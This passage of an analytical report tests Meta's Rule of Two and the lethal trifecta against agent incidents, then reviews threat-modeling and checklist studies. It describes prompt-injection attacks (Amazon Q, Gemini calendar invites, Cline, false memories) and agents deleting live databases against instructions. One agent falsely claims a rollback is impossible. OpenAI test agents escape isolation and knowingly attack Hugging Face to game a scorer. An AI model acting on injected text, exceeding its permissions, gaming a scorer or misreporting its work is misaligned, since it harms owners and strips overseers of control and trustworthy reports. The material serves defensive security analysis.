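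Meta's Mick Ayzenberg replied that [B] covers any sensitive system, so an agent without it can write and communicate freely, "but not with any systems that matter". On this reading, the insurer's payment system is sensitive, so the claims agent has all three properties and needs supervision. The clarification is consistent with Meta's original wording, which already included "sensitive systems", and with its [AC] Email-Bot, which runs in a test environment.

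If [B] includes every system whose state matters, any agent that can take a consequential action has both [B] and [C]:

- consequential action → [B] AND [C]
- untrusted content AND consequential action → [A] AND [B] AND [C] → supervision required

This is the two-condition test, so Meta's rule classifies harmful changes correctly, but only if the reviewer correctly identifies which systems are sensitive. Reviewers can usually tell whether a database contains customer records. But to decide whether a system is sensitive, they have to work out what an attacker could do by changing it, which is much of the analysis that a short rule was supposed to save. This is easy for a payment system but harder for a boiler or a store of temporary build files, both of which researchers have shown can be used in attacks.

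Ayzenberg also describes the systems that matter in terms of critical security outcomes for the agent's user. Read literally, that leaves out harm to other people, such as the friends who receive phishing messages from Email-Bot. A reviewer who reads [B] narrowly will let dangerous agents run unsupervised, but a broad reading will require approval for almost everything, and people who face constant approval requests tend to stop reading them.

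### Secrecy and integrity are separate problems

Computer security has treated secrecy and integrity separately for about fifty years. In 1973, David Bell and Leonard LaPadula of the research organization MITRE developed a mathematical model of military secrecy. Under the model, a program may not read information above its clearance, and a program that handles secrets may not write to a less secret file. These rules keep secrets from reaching programs without the clearance to read them. However, the model allows a program with low clearance to write to a more secret file, which reveals nothing but can ruin the file.

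Kenneth Biba, also at MITRE, reversed these rules in 1977 to protect integrity. A program may not read data less trustworthy than itself or write to data more trustworthy than itself. In one variant, a program may read anything, but its trust rating falls to that of the least trustworthy data it has read. Under that variant, once the claims agent opened a stranger's document, it would rank no higher than the stranger and, like the stranger, could not order payouts.

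David Clark and David Wilson argued in 1987 that businesses worry more about fraud and error than about secrecy. In their model, only certified procedures may change important data, and no one person controls every step of a transaction. An insurer could apply this by having the payout software check for a human assessor's approval of the amount in a record the agent cannot write to. The hidden text could still mislead the agent, but the agent could no longer release money on its own.

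The trifecta tests only secrecy, so passing it doesn't show that an agent protects integrity. In Schneier on Security's *Agentic AI's OODA Loop Problem* (2025), Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan argue that the field has found ways to preserve availability and confidentiality despite failures and breaches, and now has to do the same for integrity. They doubt that the architecture of today's AI agents allows this. Biba's model and Clark and Wilson's model offer a partial way around this problem because they limit what a program can do even after it has been deceived. Some newer software enforces such limits on agents, including the browsing system in Iqbal's *What It Is, Not What It Says* (2026), though that system doesn't address availability.

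### A wiping prompt in Amazon Q

In July 2025, an attacker planted a destructive prompt in the extension that adds Amazon's programming agent, Amazon Q, to the Visual Studio Code editor. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) reports that an access token with excessive permissions let the attacker add code to the extension's public repository, and that the next release automatically included it. Daily Security Review's *Amazon Q Developer Extension Compromised to Include Data-Wiping Commands* dates that release to July 17 and the discovery of the prompt to July 23. The prompt instructed the agent to restore the computer to "a near-factory state". CyberInsider reported that it called for deleting the user's home directory and cloud resources, and that the attacker said the aim was to expose "AI security theater".

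The attacker's syntax error, rather than any rule about agents, protected customers by keeping the code from running successfully. AWS found that the code had changed nothing in customers' systems. CERT.hr's *CVE-2025-8217* gives the flaw a severity score of 4.0, with a low impact on integrity and none on confidentiality or availability. That score is fair for code that didn't work, but it is a poor guide to the damage a working version would have done.

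A programming agent on a developer's computer usually has private data, reads outside material and can reach the internet, so the trifecta would flag most installations. But it would have flagged them for the risk of data theft, which the planted prompt did not involve. Blocking outgoing traffic might have saved the cloud resources, but not the files in the home directory.

Meta's rule could have missed the danger because the attacker's words arrived inside the product, not in a web page or an email. An owner who had carefully filtered everything the agent read could have classified the agent as [BC] and let it run unsupervised. The rule would have caught the attack only if the owner had also treated the vendor's updates as untrusted input, which hardly anyone does.

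### Calendar invitations that opened windows

*Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) showed that a calendar invitation could make Google's Gemini assistant operate devices in the victim's home. The attacker puts instructions in the invitation's title and needs only the victim's email address. When the victim asks Gemini about upcoming events, a calendar agent reads the title and passes it to a central model, which coordinates several specialized agents. Google had kept these agents' contexts separate and allowed only the central model to start them, but that model still read whatever each agent returned.

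The instructions planted in a calendar invitation told Gemini to wait until the user typed something like "thank you". Gemini then opened the windows, switched on the boiler or turned on the lights. Another invitation made it delete a random appointment. The researchers rated the safety impact of opening the windows as severe, because a burglar could climb in, and that of switching on the boiler as moderate. They attacked only their own accounts, and a victim's calendar settings determine whether a stranger's invitation appears automatically.

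In other scenarios in the same study, Gemini leaked emails and meeting details, so the assistant met all the conditions of both rules. But the attacks on the home didn't steal data. Closing every outgoing channel would have made Gemini pass the trifecta test, yet attackers could still have opened the windows just as easily. The Rule of Two does better here because it would require supervision. Google's response included more user confirmations for sensitive actions, stricter handling of web addresses and better detection of injections.

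The verdict would be less clear for a simpler agent that read messages from visitors and controlled only the heating. It would have no private data, so Meta's rule would require supervision only if the reviewer decided that a boiler is a sensitive system. Nassi and colleagues considered the effect of turning on a boiler to be easy to reverse and the financial cost to be minor, so a reasonable reviewer might decide that a boiler isn't sensitive.

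### The Cline release

A third case began with an agent that had little access of its own. In December 2025, the makers of Cline, an open-source programming agent, set up an AI agent on GitHub to sort issues. Anyone with a GitHub account could open an issue, its title went into the agent's prompt, and the agent could run shell commands. In *Clinejection*, the security researcher Adnan Khan (adnanthekhan) found that instructions in a title could make the agent run an attacker's code. He tested this on a copy of the repository.

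The agent had few permissions on GitHub, and the only secret it could access directly was a key for using Anthropic's model. Willison (2026) notes that it had no access to the secrets for publishing new releases. But it shared a cache of build files with the automated process that published Cline's nightly test versions. An attacker who planted altered files in that cache could run code in that process and steal its publishing keys, which also worked for regular releases.

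Khan reported the flaw on January 1, 2026, got no useful reply and published it on February 9. Cline then removed the agent within 30 minutes, according to the company's post-mortem, reposted at length in skybrian's *Postmortem* (2026). But while replacing its publishing keys, Cline deleted the wrong one and left a stolen key active. On February 17, someone used that key to publish an unauthorized version of Cline's command-line program that also installed OpenClaw on users' computers. It stayed up for about eight hours and, according to LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026), was downloaded roughly 4,000 times.

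OpenClaw is a legitimate program, and the rest of the release was unchanged, so the harm was small compared with what the key made possible. It is not certain how the intruder got the key. Khan calls the sorting agent the most obvious route, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* says only that the intruder "reportedly" exploited it.

A reviewer who checked the sorting agent before the attack would have seen public code, no customer data and restricted permissions. They could easily have passed it under the trifecta and labeled it [AC] under Meta's rule. A stricter reviewer would have counted the model key as private data, and both rules would have flagged the agent. On Ayzenberg's broad reading, the agent also had [B] because it could affect the release process. To see this, a reviewer would have had to know how GitHub shares build files, which Khan describes as often misunderstood.

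Data theft was the middle step of this attack: the attacker had to alter the build files before stealing the publishing keys, and could then alter the product. The release process, not the agent, would leak the keys, so inspecting the agent's own outgoing channels would not have covered that step. Cutting off the agent's network access would have stopped the version Khan demonstrated, which downloaded a package. Khan goes further and recommends removing the agent's shell access, no longer using shared build files for releases, and publishing test versions under a separate identity. These measures follow the principle of least privilege.

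### False memories

An attacker can also alter what an agent remembers. Nassi and colleagues cite an earlier demonstration in which someone planted disinformation in Gemini's long-term memory, where it could affect later conversations. *Utility Under Attack* (Karunanidhi, 2026) measures how much damage such memories can do, using ordinary false statements that contain no instructions. In one example, a user has 20 Spotify playlists, but the planted memory records a short exchange in which the assistant says there are 15.

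The experiment used LongMemEval, a standard test of how well agents answer questions from long conversation histories. False statements made up 1.2% of the stored material and cut accuracy from 85% to 30%. A screening system that detected 83% of indirect prompt injections let through all 360 false memories. Better screening would probably not help much, because the only thing wrong with the text is that it is false. The attacker in this test knew the questions in advance and could phrase the false statements to match them, so 30% is a pessimistic figure for an agent with less predictable users. However, the attacker did not try to refine the statements.

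An attacker can plant a false memory in an agent that reads untrusted input and can write to its own memory. The attack doesn't need private data or an outgoing channel, so a vulnerable agent can pass the trifecta test. Whether it passes the Rule of Two depends partly on whether saving a memory counts as changing state, which Meta doesn't specify. Even if saving a memory counts, the rule counts properties per session. An agent could read a web page and save a false fact from it in one session [AC]. In the next, it could start afresh and use that fact while working on company systems, which looks like [BC]. Each session passes, but together they let the attacker influence a consequential action.

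The reviewer could treat all memories from untrusted sources as untrusted input, which would make the second session [ABC]. The agent could also give such memories less weight, as Karunanidhi's system does. That system's original setting had no detectable effect. With a stronger setting, accuracy recovered from 32% to 70% in a test where most of the untrusted material was harmless. But when the correct answers themselves came from untrusted sources, the system ignored them and accuracy fell to 4%. The stronger setting protects the agent by discarding much of what it learned from untrusted sources, so it works only when the agent needs little of that information.

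### What benchmarks show about harmful actions

These cases show that attacks without data theft are possible, but not how often they succeed. Some benchmarks now separate the two kinds of harm. *AgentSecBench* (2026) has one test for leaked secrets and another that an agent fails as soon as it selects a forbidden action. *Blocking at the Boundary* (2026) lists exposing data and corrupting a result or record as separate attacker goals.

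Theft can also take more steps. *Security–Fidelity Tradeoffs* (2026) uses 252 scenarios from the older InjecAgent benchmark, half of them direct harm and half data stealing. The data-stealing scenarios include two-stage attacks, in which the agent must first fetch the data and then send it. If an agent obeys each injected step half the time, and the steps are independent, the chances are:

- one harmful action: 0.5 = 50%
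- fetching data, then sending it: 0.5 × 0.5 = 25%

The steps in a real attack are not independent, because a model that has followed one of the attacker's instructions may well follow another. Still, an attacker who needs only one action has fewer chances to fail than one who needs several.

*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on 40 programming and administration tasks. Only 11 of its 56 attacks aim to steal data. The other 45 corrupt data, gain extra privileges, disable safeguards or tamper with software that other people will install. On average, attacks succeeded 19.6% of the time. One group of 20 attacks includes no data theft, and for four models its success rate can be compared with the rate for the whole set.

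| Model | All attacks | 20 attacks without data theft |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.4% | 9.5% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 8.4% | 11.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 12.6% | 15.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 33.8% | 46.5% |

With every model, the 20 attacks without theft succeeded somewhat more often than the full set. This doesn't support the idea that an agent becomes hard to attack once data theft is impossible. It also doesn't prove that harmful actions are easier to cause than theft, because most attacks in the full set don't involve theft either, and the 20 may have been better written.

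The absolute rates are less informative, because none of these models is among today's best and the benchmark gives each one only a shell. When Nguyen and colleagues repeated 456 successful attacks from the same group of 20 in Claude Code and Codex, which offer more structured tools, only 22% worked again. GPT-5's results suggest why owners may not notice such attacks. Injections succeeded 26.3% of the time, yet the model completed the user's task in 94.3% of all attacked runs. It often treated the attacker's instructions as a necessary part of the job and carried them out along with the requested work.

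An attack is even harder to recognize when the harmful action resembles the task. *On Task, Off Track* (2026) tested a model that Meta had trained to resist prompt injection. Standard attacks, each with a fixed target, succeeded 3.2% of the time. Attacks that sought a wrong result on the user's own task succeeded 36.7% of the time, and those that sought harmful results related to the task succeeded 18.4% of the time. The fraudulent insurance claim is this kind of attack. The agent's job is to pay claims, so an approver who checks only whether the action fits the task would find nothing unusual about another payout.

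## Damage done by agents with no attacker involved

An agent that can delete a database can do so without an attacker's help. Both rules are about text that an attacker may have planted, so an agent that reads only trusted material satisfies them no matter how much it could destroy. In one of Meta's examples, a coding agent works on a company's production systems, which customers depend on, and complies as [BC] once the developers filter its inputs. Meta calls human approval a valuable extra defense here, but the rule doesn't require it. The agent could misunderstand a request to clear out test records and delete the customers' records instead, while still complying with the rule.

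Harm of this kind needs only two conditions:

- accidental damage = access to a system that matters AND the ability to change it

These are Meta's [B] and [C], so clean inputs do nothing to prevent it.

### A deletion during a code freeze

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building an app on Replit, a platform where an AI agent writes and runs code. According to SaaStr, the agent kept making changes despite orders to observe a code freeze and eleven warnings in capital letters. When some database queries returned nothing, it ran commands that deleted the live database, including 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles.

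The agent could do this because Replit then used a single database for both testing and the live app, which SaaStr hadn't realized. The agent also falsely told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible. An owner who believed this might have given up, but Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin recovered the data manually.

Nothing in SaaStr's account points to planted text. If the agent read only Lemkin's instructions and the app's own data, it passed the trifecta test and counted as [BC] under Meta's rule. The freeze failed because nothing enforced it beyond an instruction to the model. Replit's main repair was to change what the agent could reach. According to Replit's documentation, the agent's sessions now connect to a separate development database, so its changes there don't directly modify live data.

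### Nine seconds at PocketOS

On April 24, 2026, an agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software that car-rental businesses use for reservations and payments. The company's founder, Jer Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing routine work in a staging environment, a version of the system for testing. He says it ran into a credential mismatch and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider.

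The agent searched for an access token and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains and didn't know it could also delete storage. A single request, which took nine seconds, deleted the live database and apparently its backups.

Crane quotes the agent as saying it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had broken its rule against destructive commands. This explanation is weak evidence compared with the token's permissions, because a model can write a plausible account of an error that is wrong about the cause.

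The next morning, customers arrived to collect cars that the rental businesses had no record of. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup and started rebuilding bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports a 30-hour outage. Railway then recovered the data, and Crane confirmed this on April 27 in a post quoted by Tom's Hardware. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says the company keeps disaster backups offsite and that the agent's request had made the backups look unavailable.

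Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about the token. Crane says that every Railway token had full powers. Abdelwahab says that some tokens were limited to a workspace, project or environment, but admits that the easiest way to create a token gave it more access than the work required. Both may be partly right, because those limits control where a token works, while Crane also wanted limits on what it can do. A token restricted to the production project might still have been able to delete that project's storage.

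A reviewer who looked only at the task would have seen an agent working in a test environment and would not have recorded [B]. A reviewer who also found the token and knew what it allowed would have recorded both [B] and [C]. In either case the agent passes both rules if it read nothing untrusted, and Crane does not mention it reading any outside text.

### Ten good runs and a bad one

In September 2026, a developer reported that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 live files in 103 seconds, according to TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds*. The story rests on a Reddit post that the developer has since deleted. InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026) gives more details. The developer had told the agent to copy some files, fix and test the copies, and leave the originals alone. But the test copy contained 614 Windows folders that were pointers to the live files. While clearing out the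 old copy, the agent followed the pointers and deleted the live files. It also destroyed the file versions stored in Git, the system that records a project's history, removing the most obvious way to recover the files.

This was the last of eleven tasks, and the first ten had gone well. Those ten successes were weak evidence of safety. If one such task in ten goes badly wrong, and the tasks are independent, the chance of ten good runs in a row is still:

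- 0.9^10 ≈ 0.35

The instructions came from the developer and the files were the developer's own, so this agent also looks like [BC].

A strict reviewer could have flagged any of these three agents, because programming agents usually read some outside material, such as documentation or code packages. The flag would have prevented the damage only if the owner had responded by cutting off the agent's access to live systems. Filtering the inputs would have satisfied both rules equally well without protecting any files.

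### What Anthropic's checker stopped

Anthropic reports that auto mode prevented a much larger accident inside the company. During a long session, Claude tried to kill processes across roughly 2,000 pods (groups of programs running on shared computers) and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of GPUs. Auto mode's checker flagged the commands before they ran. Anthropic mentions no attacker.

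In another internal case, an upload to a company drive failed, and Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. Inputs free of malicious content therefore don't guarantee confidentiality either, since access to private data and a way to send it outside the company were enough for a leak. In a third case, someone asked for read-only access to billing, and Claude chose a role with full administrative control of the account.

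Anthropic chose these examples, so they don't show how often the checker fails. But they are a reason to keep an approval step for agents that Meta's rule would let run without one.

Individual cases don't show how common such accidents are. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, from the security vendor Cyera, counts 188 cases without an attacker, but calculating a rate would require knowing how many agents were running. The cause of an accident can also be disputed. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes the loss of a finished season of a Swedish show. A newspaper's sources blamed an AI agent with access to the production server, while the broadcaster blamed "the human factor". Both could be right if a person gave the agent that access.

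### The agents that broke into Hugging Face

In the three deletions, the agents seem to have misjudged what they were doing or what it would affect. But in July 2026, OpenAI's agents took actions that many of them had recognized as outside their task. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must break into a target program through one specified flaw and retrieve a hidden string, called a flag. The instructions ruled out other approaches. The test's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of the targets cannot be broken into that way, which would mean many agents had an impossible task.

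METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used an unsanctioned message board, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets.

METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could trick it, and that stealing answers was a lesser aim. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 showed interest in the scorer, and it was the main motive for about 60. Roughly 30 were mainly looking for solutions or records of other agents' attempts. These figures are approximate because an AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, classified the motives, and the investigators had no time to check its work closely. The same model had also powered about 5% of the agents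 in the attack.

The agents had already worked out how to generate the flags. They attacked because they believed the scorer would reject any flag they had not obtained through the specified flaw. As far as METR could establish, OpenAI had no such check, so the agents could have cheated without attacking anyone.

Many agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was out of scope. One noted that the user "only authorizes target server, not HF infra". They usually continued anyway, although one agent refused to take part and another vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner. METR searched the transcripts and found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that alerted one.

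A rule about untrusted input doesn't describe this case well, because no outsider planted the goal. OpenAI had given the agents a legitimate task with explicit limits, which they broke to get a passing score. One could reasonably object that once the agents found the message board, they read requests from other agents and may have taken them as instructions. Those messages were untrusted input by Adversa AI's broad definition.

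But only 25 of the 100 agents gave a direct assignment or a division of labor as a reason for joining. The agent that founded the main board was already looking for ways to cheat before it exchanged any messages there. Blocking the messages would probably have made the attack much smaller, since the agents depended on shared discoveries, but it would not have removed the reason to cheat.

The case also undermines both rules' assumption that an agent's properties are the ones its designer gave it. The first agents in METR's data started on July 7. By July 10, agents had gained wider internet access and found working Hugging Face credentials. A reviewer's classification would have been out of date within three days, even though nobody at OpenAI had connected a new tool.

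### Is a pass a general clearance?

Meta's rule has a good defense against these examples, because Meta excluded agent mistakes and excessive privileges from its scope. On this view, an accidental deletion doesn't refute the rule, and the fault lies with anyone who assumes that an agent that passes is safe in every respect.

This is a correct reading of Meta's post, but the rule also tells developers when they may do without supervision, and supervision catches mistakes as well as attacks. Suppose that attacks on an unsupervised agent would cause one incident a year, that its own mistakes would cause three, and that an approval step stops half of each. The developers can keep all three properties and supervise the agent, or clean up its inputs and let it run alone as [BC]:

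- [ABC] with supervision: 0.5 × (1 + 3) = 2 incidents a year
- [BC] without supervision: 0 + 3 = 3 incidents a year

The second design causes more damage than the first, even though it stops every attack. These numbers are invented, and the second design would do better if attacks were more common than mistakes. Meta doesn't recommend dropping supervision, but a team that wants fewer interruptions can use the rule to justify doing so.

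### Controls that work without an attacker

Narrow permissions limit the damage a mistake can do. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, recounts how a developer connected Claude Opus 5 directly to a website's live database. The agent gave a database tool the address of the live database instead of a temporary one, and because the tool always wipes its temporary database before use, it reset all 22 tables. The developer restored most of the data from backups and other sources. With read-only access, the agent could not have caused the loss. At PocketOS, though, the agent could reach a powerful token, so a reviewer has to consider every credential an agent could find, not just those it was meant to use.

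Isolation keeps an agent's work away from live systems, as Replit's separate databases now do, but it fails if the boundary has gaps. The developer's test copy in September had 614 gaps, and OpenAI's supposedly isolated agents communicated through a shared internal service.

Making actions reversible helps even when an agent misuses a permission it has. Railway's dashboard already delayed deletions by 48 hours, but the route the agent used did not. Railway has since extended the delay to that route. Abdelwahab sums up the principle as "make the destructive thing slow, make the recoverable thing fast". Payments and published reports still need a check beforehand, because a delay is less useful for them.

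Backups are the last resort, and they have to be stored where the agent cannot delete them. On November 4, 2026, while handling a request to renumber pages, Claude deleted the syllabus and a year of lecture notes belonging to William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago. Cross (2026), in *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes*, reports that Baude recovered them only because Dropbox kept earlier versions outside Claude's reach. Owners also don't know whether a backup works until they have tried restoring it. The Swedish show had a backup system, but it failed, and the producers had to recut the season from raw footage.

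### A short rule for irreversible damage

Someone could compress much of this into another two-condition test:

- flagged = the agent can change something that matters AND nobody can undo the change

This question suits accidents better than either existing rule, and it covers payments and leaks as well as deletions. But the owners in these cases would probably have answered it wrongly. SaaStr thought its test and live databases were separate, Crane thought the token only managed domains, and the developer in September thought the agent was working on a copy. All three could have said in good faith that their agents couldn't damage live data. Owners can also misjudge whether damage is reversible, as Crane did when he believed his recent data was gone.

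The Hugging Face attack would be even harder to classify, because the reviewer would have had to foresee both the access the agents later gained and the harm they could do to another company.

For ordinary accidents, an owner can replace some of these guesses with a test by creating a disposable database, trying to delete it with the agent's credentials, and then restoring it from a backup. At PocketOS, this test would have revealed the danger only if somebody had also tried the token in the unrelated file.

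## What experiments on threat modeling and checklists have found

Owners who misjudge what their agents can reach might do better with a systematic method. Researchers have tested such methods on ordinary software, mostly with students and mostly with STRIDE, Microsoft's method of threat modeling. The name lists six kinds of threat:

- spoofing: a person or program poses as another
- tampering: an attacker alters data or code
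- repudiation: a user can deny having done something
- information disclosure: private data reaches the wrong people
- denial of service: legitimate users can't use the system
- elevation of privilege: an attacker gains powers they shouldn't have

In *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*, Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen explain that reviewers first draw the system as a data flow diagram, which shows processes, data stores, outside parties such as users, and the data flows between them. The reviewers then use a table to look up which types of threat to consider for each element: two for an outside party, all six for a process, and three for a data store or data flow. For each type of threat to an element, they go through a catalog of examples, discard those that don't apply and write up the rest.

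The work grows quickly. One team in the study drew a diagram with one outside party, two processes, one store and six flows, which gives:

- 1 × 2 + 2 × 6 + 1 × 3 + 6 × 3 = 35 matches

Each match can lead to several example threats. The lethal trifecta, by comparison, asks three questions about the whole system.

### How much trained students missed

Scandariato and colleagues had 57 master's students apply STRIDE to an online newspaper system, working in small teams from about 50 pages of documentation. The main results come from the first two years of the study, with 41 students in ten teams. On average, a team found 21 correct threats, reported 5 incorrect ones and missed 39. Average precision was 81% and average recall 36%. Teams found 1.8 correct threats per hour, or half that counting the time they spent writing them up.

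Recall ranged from 13% for the worst team to 96% for the best. Without the best team, the average falls to 29%. Teams that spent longer did not reliably find more. In the third year, 16 students analyzed a version of the system that already had some access controls, and their recall was 31%.

Even these figures may overstate how well the teams did. The researchers used STRIDE's catalog to decide which threats a team should have found, so threats outside the catalog never counted as missed. Professionals might do better than students, although these students had more training than most practitioners who used the method at Microsoft.

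The students rated the work as easy or of normal difficulty, and their answers and later discussions suggested that they didn't realize how much they had missed. Teams that found searching for threats harder tended to find more of them. Feeling finished is therefore poor evidence that a review is complete, and a short rule makes it much easier for a reviewer to feel finished.

The study had no comparison group, so it can't show how much STRIDE helped, but one observation from the third year suggests that it did help. Before using STRIDE, all four teams had not specified how users should prove their identity, even though the assignment asked for it. Afterwards, they called for hard-to-guess passwords, sessions that expire and monitoring of suspicious logins. By then they also knew the system better, which may explain part of the improvement.

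### Two ways to apply STRIDE

Reviewers can go through a diagram one element at a time or consider the interactions between elements. *Two architectural threat analysis techniques compared* (Tuma and Scandariato, 2018) tested these two approaches against each other. *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (Mbaka and Tuma, 2022) repeated the comparison with 45 students, most of them in pairs, who analyzed a home monitoring system.

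| | Correct threats per team | Correct threats per hour | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018, by element | 14.3 | 4.35 | 62% |
| 2018, by interaction | 11.6 | 3.27 | 58% |
| 2022, by element | 5.3 | 2.5 | 40% |
| 2022, by interaction | 5.9 | 3.57 | 43% |

Reviewers who worked by element did slightly better in the first experiment and slightly worse in the second, but none of these differences was statistically significant. Mbaka and Tuma also tested whether the variants were equivalent, defined as differing by less than half a correct threat per hour and less than five percentage points of precision, but the data couldn't establish that either. The original experiment found a significant difference in recall, but the replication didn't measure recall, so it can't show how many threats reviewers miss with each variant.

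Precision was low in 2022 partly because the researchers automatically rejected any threat without a proper description, and at least one team using each variant had submitted many of those. One team submitted 70 threats, of which 63 counted as wrong.

### The longer list was not the better one

Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues (2019), in *Finding Security Threats That Matter*, observed seven experts at an automotive company as they analyzed a phone app for updating a vehicle's control software. A team of three used ordinary STRIDE, in which analysts look for every threat and rank the threats at the end. A team of four used eSTRIDE, a variant in which analysts first identify the most important assets and then trace them through the system. Each team had up to six hours.

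| | STRIDE | eSTRIDE |
|---|---|---|
| Threats listed | 27 | 13 |
| Confirmed | 12 | 13 |
| Too little detail to judge | 15 | 0 |
| Confirmed and high priority | 4 | 8 |

Of the STRIDE team's 27 threats, 15 came without a realistic attack or a specific weakness. For example, the team noted that "the phone can be hacked" but never discussed how. A manager who saw only the two teams' lists would probably have judged the STRIDE team twice as thorough. Tuma and colleagues excluded the vague threats when they calculated precision, and both teams scored 100%. If those threats counted as failures, the STRIDE team's precision would be 12/27, or 44%.

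The teams had only six confirmed threats in common, which gives an upper limit on how complete either review was:

- confirmed by at least one team = 12 + 13 − 6 = 19
- highest possible recall = 13 / 19 ≈ 68%

The true recall may be much lower, since nobody knows what both teams missed.

The eSTRIDE team found all the high-priority threats that the other team found, and four more. Because each method had only one team, the people may have mattered more than the method. The researchers were also testing a technique they had developed themselves. A longer, later paper, also called *Finding Security Threats That Matter*, added a second company whose participants were security novices. Across all 15 participants, the two methods again produced equal numbers of threats in a given time, and eSTRIDE users found twice as many important ones. Security expertise had only a small effect.

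These results suggest that a method can ignore much of a system and still find more of the serious threats, which is encouraging for short rules. But the eSTRIDE teams first worked out which assets mattered in their system. Reviewers using the trifecta skip that step because the rule treats private data as the asset, so they start with the wrong asset when the one that matters is a bank account or a production database.

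### Asking people to look for security problems

Checklists resemble the short rules for agents more than STRIDE does. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) asked 150 people, mostly professional software engineers, to review 160 lines of Java code for registering users on a website. The researchers had planted two security flaws in the code. It could write users' personal details to an error log, and it protected passwords with MD5, an outdated method that attackers can break quickly.

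Braz and colleagues randomly assigned the reviewers to four groups. They did not mention security to the first group. The second received an instruction to look for security problems, with a definition of a vulnerability. The third received the same instruction and a general checklist with 22 items. The fourth received the same instruction and a tailored checklist with only the seven items relevant to this code. Both checklists included an item for each planted flaw.

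| Group | Reviewers | Found the log flaw | Found the MD5 flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mention of security | 33 | 3% | 21% |
| Instruction only | 41 | 46% | 61% |
| Instruction and general checklist | 35 | 46% | 57% |
| Instruction and tailored checklist | 41 | 46% | 68% |

Braz and colleagues report that the instruction made people eight times as likely to find a flaw. That figure is a ratio of odds, not of probabilities. Counting both flaws together, reviewers with no instruction made 8 of 66 possible discoveries, and those with only the instruction made 44 of 82:

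- ratio of odds = (44 / 38) / (8 / 58) ≈ 8.4
- ratio of probabilities = (44 / 82) / (8 / 66) ≈ 4.4

So detection rose from about 12% to 54%, which is still a huge gain from a few sentences.

The checklists added no statistically significant improvement, but the groups were too small to detect a moderate benefit. For the MD5 flaw, the data are compatible with the tailored checklist having any effect from a loss of about 13 percentage points to a gain of about 28. The researchers had calculated how many participants they needed to detect the effect of the instruction, not to make the smaller comparison between checklists.

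The reviewers' comments suggest why a checklist might add little. Several noticed a flaw before they reached the item about it. Others read the item but didn't know enough to apply it, such as one who hadn't known that MD5 was so vulnerable. Of the 76 reviewers with a checklist, 32 considered it helpful. Some probably were helped, since they described going back to the code after reading an item, but overall, reviewers with a checklist did no better than those without one.

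Only 165 of the 522 people who opened the experiment finished it, and they may have been unusually patient. The results also cover only the two planted flaws, so they don't show whether the instruction made people report more harmless code too.

Other experiments also suggest that asking developers to consider security helps. Braz and colleagues describe a study by Naiakshina and others in which 40 computer science students wrote code for storing passwords. None of the 20 students whose task didn't mention security stored the passwords securely, while 12 of the 20 who were told to write a secure solution took some precautions.

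### Checklists and scenarios in older inspections

The evidence on checklists was mixed long before AI agents. In the 1990s, Adam Porter, Lawrence Votta and Victor Basili had graduate students look for faults in software requirements, which are documents that describe what a program must do. Some students worked unaided, some used a checklist, and others followed a scenario, a procedure for finding one class of fault. The checklist users did not find significantly more faults than the unaided readers, a result that Braz and colleagues cite. The students with scenarios found more than either group, although later replications had mixed results.

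Checklists did better in another student experiment that Braz and colleagues cite, helping readers find more problems with half as many false alarms. Yet another found no significant difference in efficiency. Outside the laboratory, one analysis found that outsiders were 2.92 times as likely to discover a new vulnerability when the developers had not followed a security checklist. But careful developers are more likely to use checklists, so the checklist may not have caused the difference.

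The trifecta resembles both a checklist and a scenario. It has three items to check, but Willison's explanation is closer to a scenario, in which an attacker's text comes in, the agent fetches private data, and the data goes out. A reviewer who traces that path through an agent does more than answer three yes-or-no questions. If scenarios do work better than checklists, the trifecta could be more useful as a description of an attack than as a checklist.

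### The same instruction given to a coding agent

Asking language models for security also affects the code they write. Andročec (2026), in *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings*, had Claude Code and Codex build web applications from 100 specifications. Each agent built every application twice, once from a plain prompt and once from the same prompt with a paragraph of security requirements added. Security scanners reported 35% fewer problems per application with the added paragraph, and the reduction was the same for both agents.

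The paragraph also roughly doubled the number of outside software packages that the applications declared. It asked for protected passwords and secure login sessions, and the agents often added support for these to applications without user logins. High-severity problems in the agents' own code fell by nearly half, but high-severity warnings about outside packages increased. A security rule can therefore remove some weaknesses from a design and add others, and a reviewer who checks only whether the agent followed the rule would miss the new ones.

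The counts are scanner reports, not confirmed vulnerabilities. The security paragraph also named specific measures, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of a general reminder. Andročec cites the BaxBench benchmark, in which a general reminder helped models that reason before answering but not other models.

### Reviews with a language model's help

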